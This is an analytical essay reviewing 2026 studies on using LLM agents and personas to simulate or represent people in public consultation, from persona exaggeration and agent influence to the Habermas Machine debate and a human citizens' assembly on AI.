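Personas can exaggerate people's views before any discussion begins, as Flechtner's persona pilot suggested. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from a US election survey and asked them to rate both parties from 0 to 100. With the full personas, the gap between agents' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the survey's respondents. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents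 described Democrats the same way.

The exaggeration carried over into a simulated social network, where agents formed almost no links across party lines, compared with 21.5% of links among US legislators on Twitter. No version of the personas matched all the human data. Removing the statements about whom an agent loved or hated corrected the ratings but left the network divided. Removing party identity as well produced many more links between the parties but made the ratings gap narrower than in the survey.

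Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how survey answers are turned into instructions. People answer every question on a survey, even about topics they rarely think about, but each answer becomes a permanent part of the agent's character. A tenant who mildly dislikes construction noise could be simulated by an agent that mentions noise in every message.

An exaggerated persona can still be useful to someone whose own beliefs are less accurate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), chatbots playing Democrats and Republicans expressed more extreme views than the people they represented. But Democrats had so badly underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products that the Republican chatbot was more accurate than their own beliefs. An official who already knows the tenants well would gain less from such a persona.

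The choice of task also affects how much conflict appears. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had agents write policies on behalf of simulated people. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for the others.

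Using a fixed budget in the simulation is reasonable when the real decision has one, and it can expose conflicts that a vague policy statement hides. But part of the conflict then comes from the task. If the city could raise more money for replacement flats, a simulation with a fixed budget would make the tenants and the owners look more opposed than they are.

Instructions that keep an agent from conceding can also give it more influence. In 5,947 budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and models. They measured influence by how close the final budget was to what each simulated person had wanted. Agents had more influence when their instructions made them less cooperative or more long-winded, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral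 Large had less. Mixing models to preserve disagreement can therefore give some stakeholders a stronger advocate than others.

Human data can help researchers choose a realistic level of conflict, as fine-tuning on DEBATE did for agents' convergence. Without such data, an official could repeat the simulation across a range of settings and report all the results. If the agents in a Belief Engine simulation endorse the phased pilot at an uptake of 0.4 but split at 0.2, their agreement depends on the uptake value the researchers chose.

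## Simulated consensus in public consultation and policy

The harm from a false agreement depends on how an official uses the agents. In the housing simulation, agents replace the participants, so no tenant or owner takes part. In other systems, agents represent identified people, who brief them beforehand and can check what the agents wrote. A model can also draft statements that people then judge.

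If agents replaced the participants, the official may conclude that residents would accept the phased pilot, although no resident has seen it. If agents spoke for specific people, the official may treat an agent's vote as that person's consent. If residents endorsed a statement written by a model, their support is real, but the official may wrongly assume they all understood it the same way.

### Agents in place of participants

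None of the studies discussed so far documents a public body relying on simulated deliberation to make a decision, but such cases may exist, since the studies did not survey government practice. The nearest example, described in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, is a trial in the London borough of Camden that used AI to support a consultation with real people. More than 1,200 residents took part in the first phase, which asked about adult social care.

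An official who relied on simulated participants could mistake one agent's ideas for the group's, because a unanimous vote on the finished text would not show how much of it came from one role. In the constitution-making simulation in *Can AI agents make law?*, an agent playing a digital-rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source. The other agents supplied about 15% each, except the adversarial Hegemon, which supplied 7% and was present in only half of the sessions. The expert's share was similar across model families.

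### Agents that speak for identified people

Anthis and colleagues use the term "pluralistic agents" for agents that represent individuals. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then joins a group discussion, in which every agent sends one message per round. After each round, a separate Policy Writer agent revises the group's draft.

In a preregistered trial, 746 people in the United States tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. In the first, an agent represented them. In the second, they wrote their own messages in a discussion with four agents playing simulated people. In the third, the baseline, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion. None of the three involved a discussion with other humans, so the trial can't show how agents compare with an ordinary public meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to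 imagine that comparison.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct participation, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures, a questionnaire completed after each process. Agents closed about half of the satisfaction gap on the 1-to-10 scale (0.8 of 1.5 points) and 40% of it in ratings collected during the processes. The remaining fairness gap between agents and direct participation was not statistically significant.

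People can be satisfied with a process that represents them poorly. Participants generally agreed that their agent had expressed their opinions accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the surveys before and after the process. Some of that change may be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. Even so, an agent that relies on an earlier interview may argue for a view the person no longer holds.

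An agent's instructions also affect how much influence the person it represents has. In their separate simulations, Anthis and colleagues measured influence as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the budget shares a person wanted and the final shares. If a tenant wants shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the final budget gives each priority 25%, the differences add up to 40 points and the score is 80. Scores rose when agents were long-winded or uncooperative, and when they stated the person's preferred numbers, especially without exaggerating them. Whether an agent relied on logical arguments or personal stories made no detectable difference.

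Two tenants who want the same thing could therefore have unequal influence because one told their agent to write more. An official who saw only the final budget would not know this. In the trial, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, report on a public platform where agents also act while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a profile and periodically joins new discussions. There, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the group statements agents have proposed. A voting rule then selects one statement as the consensus.

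Opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile were more similar to others in the same discussion (0.745 on average) than opinions written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 profile-based opinions began with the same words. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the model's prior on a topic instead of what the agent knows about its user. The comparison between profiles and interviews is tentative because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the two kinds of opinion may have come from discussions on different subjects.

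Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have checked them. Correcting an agent also doesn't change its earlier opinions in other discussions. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next reviews it, so a user's ranking can temporarily include a statement that neither the user nor the agent has assessed.

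Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. One AI judge rated the platform's statements more representative than a simple model-written summary in 62% of decisive comparisons. For statements from a model told to be specific, the figure was only 26%. But a second judge's figures were 93% and 87%, so it is unclear how much less representative a specific statement has to be. Both judges rated the platform's statements as hard to act on, with scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction without specifics, which would also describe "a phased pilot with safeguards".

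An agent may represent some people better than others. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between policy proposals and tested them on choices left out of the training data. The models' predictions were more accurate than predictions that assumed everyone backs the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. The models were most accurate for younger, liberal and more educated participants, so a consultation that relied on such agents could misrepresent older or less educated residents more often.

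### Bridging statements from lawmaker agents

Augmented democracy is the idea of using software agents to let people take part in more political decisions, and in more detail, than elections allow. Gudiño-Rosero extends it from citizens to parties by building agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. On each new legislative project, an agent's position has to match the lawmaker's recorded vote. This prevents a common failure in simulations, where an agent stops representing its assigned side.

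A mediating model reads the positions of a party's agents and writes four candidate bridging statements, each meant to express common ground in up to 200 tokens. The agents rate every candidate and list what it omits or distorts. The mediator adopts the candidate with the highest average rating and uses the comments to write four more. The process runs for five rounds in total.

Gudiño-Rosero sorts a party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records, then measures how many factions a statement covers. A faction counts as covered if its agents give the statement an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5, and coverage is the share of factions that pass. Each faction has equal weight, regardless of size. However, the average can hide dissent within a faction. If two agents give ratings of 5 and 2.6, their average is 3.8, so their faction counts as covered even though one of them is dissatisfied.

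The test used 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. In 47 of 62 comparisons, the bridging statements had clearly higher coverage than the party's own press release. The table also includes a check in which a model rated the texts from the lawmakers' speeches on the same projects. The last column shows how closely the two sets of ratings agreed on the press releases.

| Party | Higher coverage, agents' ratings | Higher coverage, speech-based ratings | Correlation between ratings |
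|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not given |

The advantage largely disappears for the Liberals in the check but remains for the Centre. However, the low correlation for the Centre suggests that its agents do not reflect its lawmakers' views well. The comparison also favours the bridging statements, because the mediator revised them using comments from the same agents that graded them, while the press releases stayed fixed. A party may also use press releases to persuade voters by appearing united.

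The Centre's texts on a proposed climate fund show what a bridging statement can omit. Both the press release and the bridging statement oppose the fund because it could increase borrowing and taxes. The press release puts the cost at up to 9.5 billion francs a year and says the government already spends about 2 billion on climate protection and the energy transition. The bridging statement omits both figures, but adds concerns about centralisation and the burden on cantons, and describes climate protection and social justice as important goals.

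The bridging statement therefore includes more viewpoints but fewer facts that a voter could check. It also begins with "We oppose", so a reader couldn't tell if some of the party's lawmakers supported the fund. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that combining minority concerns into a single voice can raise coverage while hiding disputes that voters need to see, and proposes that future statements list where lawmakers disagree. For the renovation plan, such a statement would report that the union demands a right to return and the owners reject it, instead of saying that everyone values safeguards.

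### The dispute over the Habermas Machine

The best-known system for drafting statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts candidate group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to select which statements the group sees. The members then rank these statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised version.

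The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, so a large minority did not.

Flechtner argues that this preference doesn't show that participants integrated one another's views. The model may simply have found wording that everyone could accept, and participants never talked to one another directly. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, meaning that it fits both explanations. The Deliberative Reason Index could help distinguish them by showing whether participants' reasons and preferences fit together better afterwards.

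Flechtner also argues that language models have trouble producing coherent rankings, but this argument is less persuasive. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings with a model trained on real participants' rankings, and people then rank the resulting statements themselves. A bad prediction could keep a good statement from reaching the group, but it wouldn't change how people rank the statements they see.

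*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so optimising for it may conflict with the theory that the Habermas Machine is named after. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticises the system as an attempt to solve political problems with technology.

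The developers claim less than some of these criticisms suggest. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could therefore record the group's agreement on one point and disagreement on another. They also describe the system's outputs as proposals for people to criticise or reject, not as binding policy.

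Their evidence addresses part of the objection. Groups were less divided after using the system, and participants often reported learning about other views and almost never felt pressured to adopt one. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. But people can move closer together without understanding one another's reasons, so these results don't settle Flechtner's question. Tessler and colleagues say that the original design prioritized combining opinions fairly over the quality of their substance.

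They published this defence in January 2026, before Flechtner's critique. It reports no trial in which a real decision depended on the statements, and it leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a decision did depend on them. The closest test was a virtual assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. Dong and colleagues note that it consisted of three one-hour sessions on nine questions, without the expert testimony or fact-finding of a typical citizens' assembly.

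Results from groups of at most five people may not carry over to a whole city. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest instead dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the statements in stages. Residents could inspect the text at every stage, but each merger could also drop a condition such as the right to return.

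An official who treats a popular statement only as wording people accept does not need to know whether they reasoned their way to it. Before acting on "a phased pilot with safeguards", however, the official should ask the people who endorsed it about concrete cases, such as whether the owners may stop work while tenants are still in temporary flats.

### A human assembly that agreed on some things

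In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposals with strong consensus, after more than 1,000 hours of work in total. This was about 25 hours per person, far more than in any of the online trials.

The assembly's conclusions were cautious, much like those of many simulations. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the assembly recommended pilot projects for new applications, regular independent reviews and staff training. People who have deliberated at length may also want a pilot, so a call for one is not in itself a sign of simulated agreement.

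Unlike the vote on the phased pilot, the Snohomish record shows officials that more than 15 proposals did not receive the assembly's approval. That count doesn't explain why the proposals failed. Members may have opposed them, found them redundant or run out of time.

Some of this contrast comes from the format. The residents voted on separate proposals, while agents that must write one shared text can't record partial agreement. The official could have the housing agents vote separately on the start date, the right to return, the cost limit and the other terms. If they approved every term, that would be a reason to look more closely, although one assembly is too few to show how often people normally reject proposals.

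### What officials and represented people can check

Flechtner distinguishes between using a model as a tool, where people decide what counts as a good reason, and treating its output as a position that already deserves weight. The same text can be used either way. An official who shows tenants the agents' draft and asks what is wrong with it is using the model as a tool, but one who tells the city council that five stakeholder groups support the plan is substituting the agents' votes for the groups' own.

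In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck proposes standards for governments that use AI to condense public input. The results should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the original evidence and be open to challenge by the people represented. Governments should also make clear how the input affects decisions.

A simulation that replaces participants can't meet all of these standards, because there are no participants' statements for its results to represent faithfully. The official can still publish the agents' instructions, the transcripts and the votes on each term, so the real tenants' union can see what its agent conceded. A system that represents identified people can go further by asking them to approve a position before it counts. Habermolt's users rarely made corrections, so the official should record a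 missing reply as unknown, not as consent.

People who rent rooms without a lease are harder to protect. They can't challenge an agent they don't know exists, and the simulation may not include one for them at all. Publishing the transcripts won't help unless someone also takes the draft plan to them and asks what it would do to their homes.
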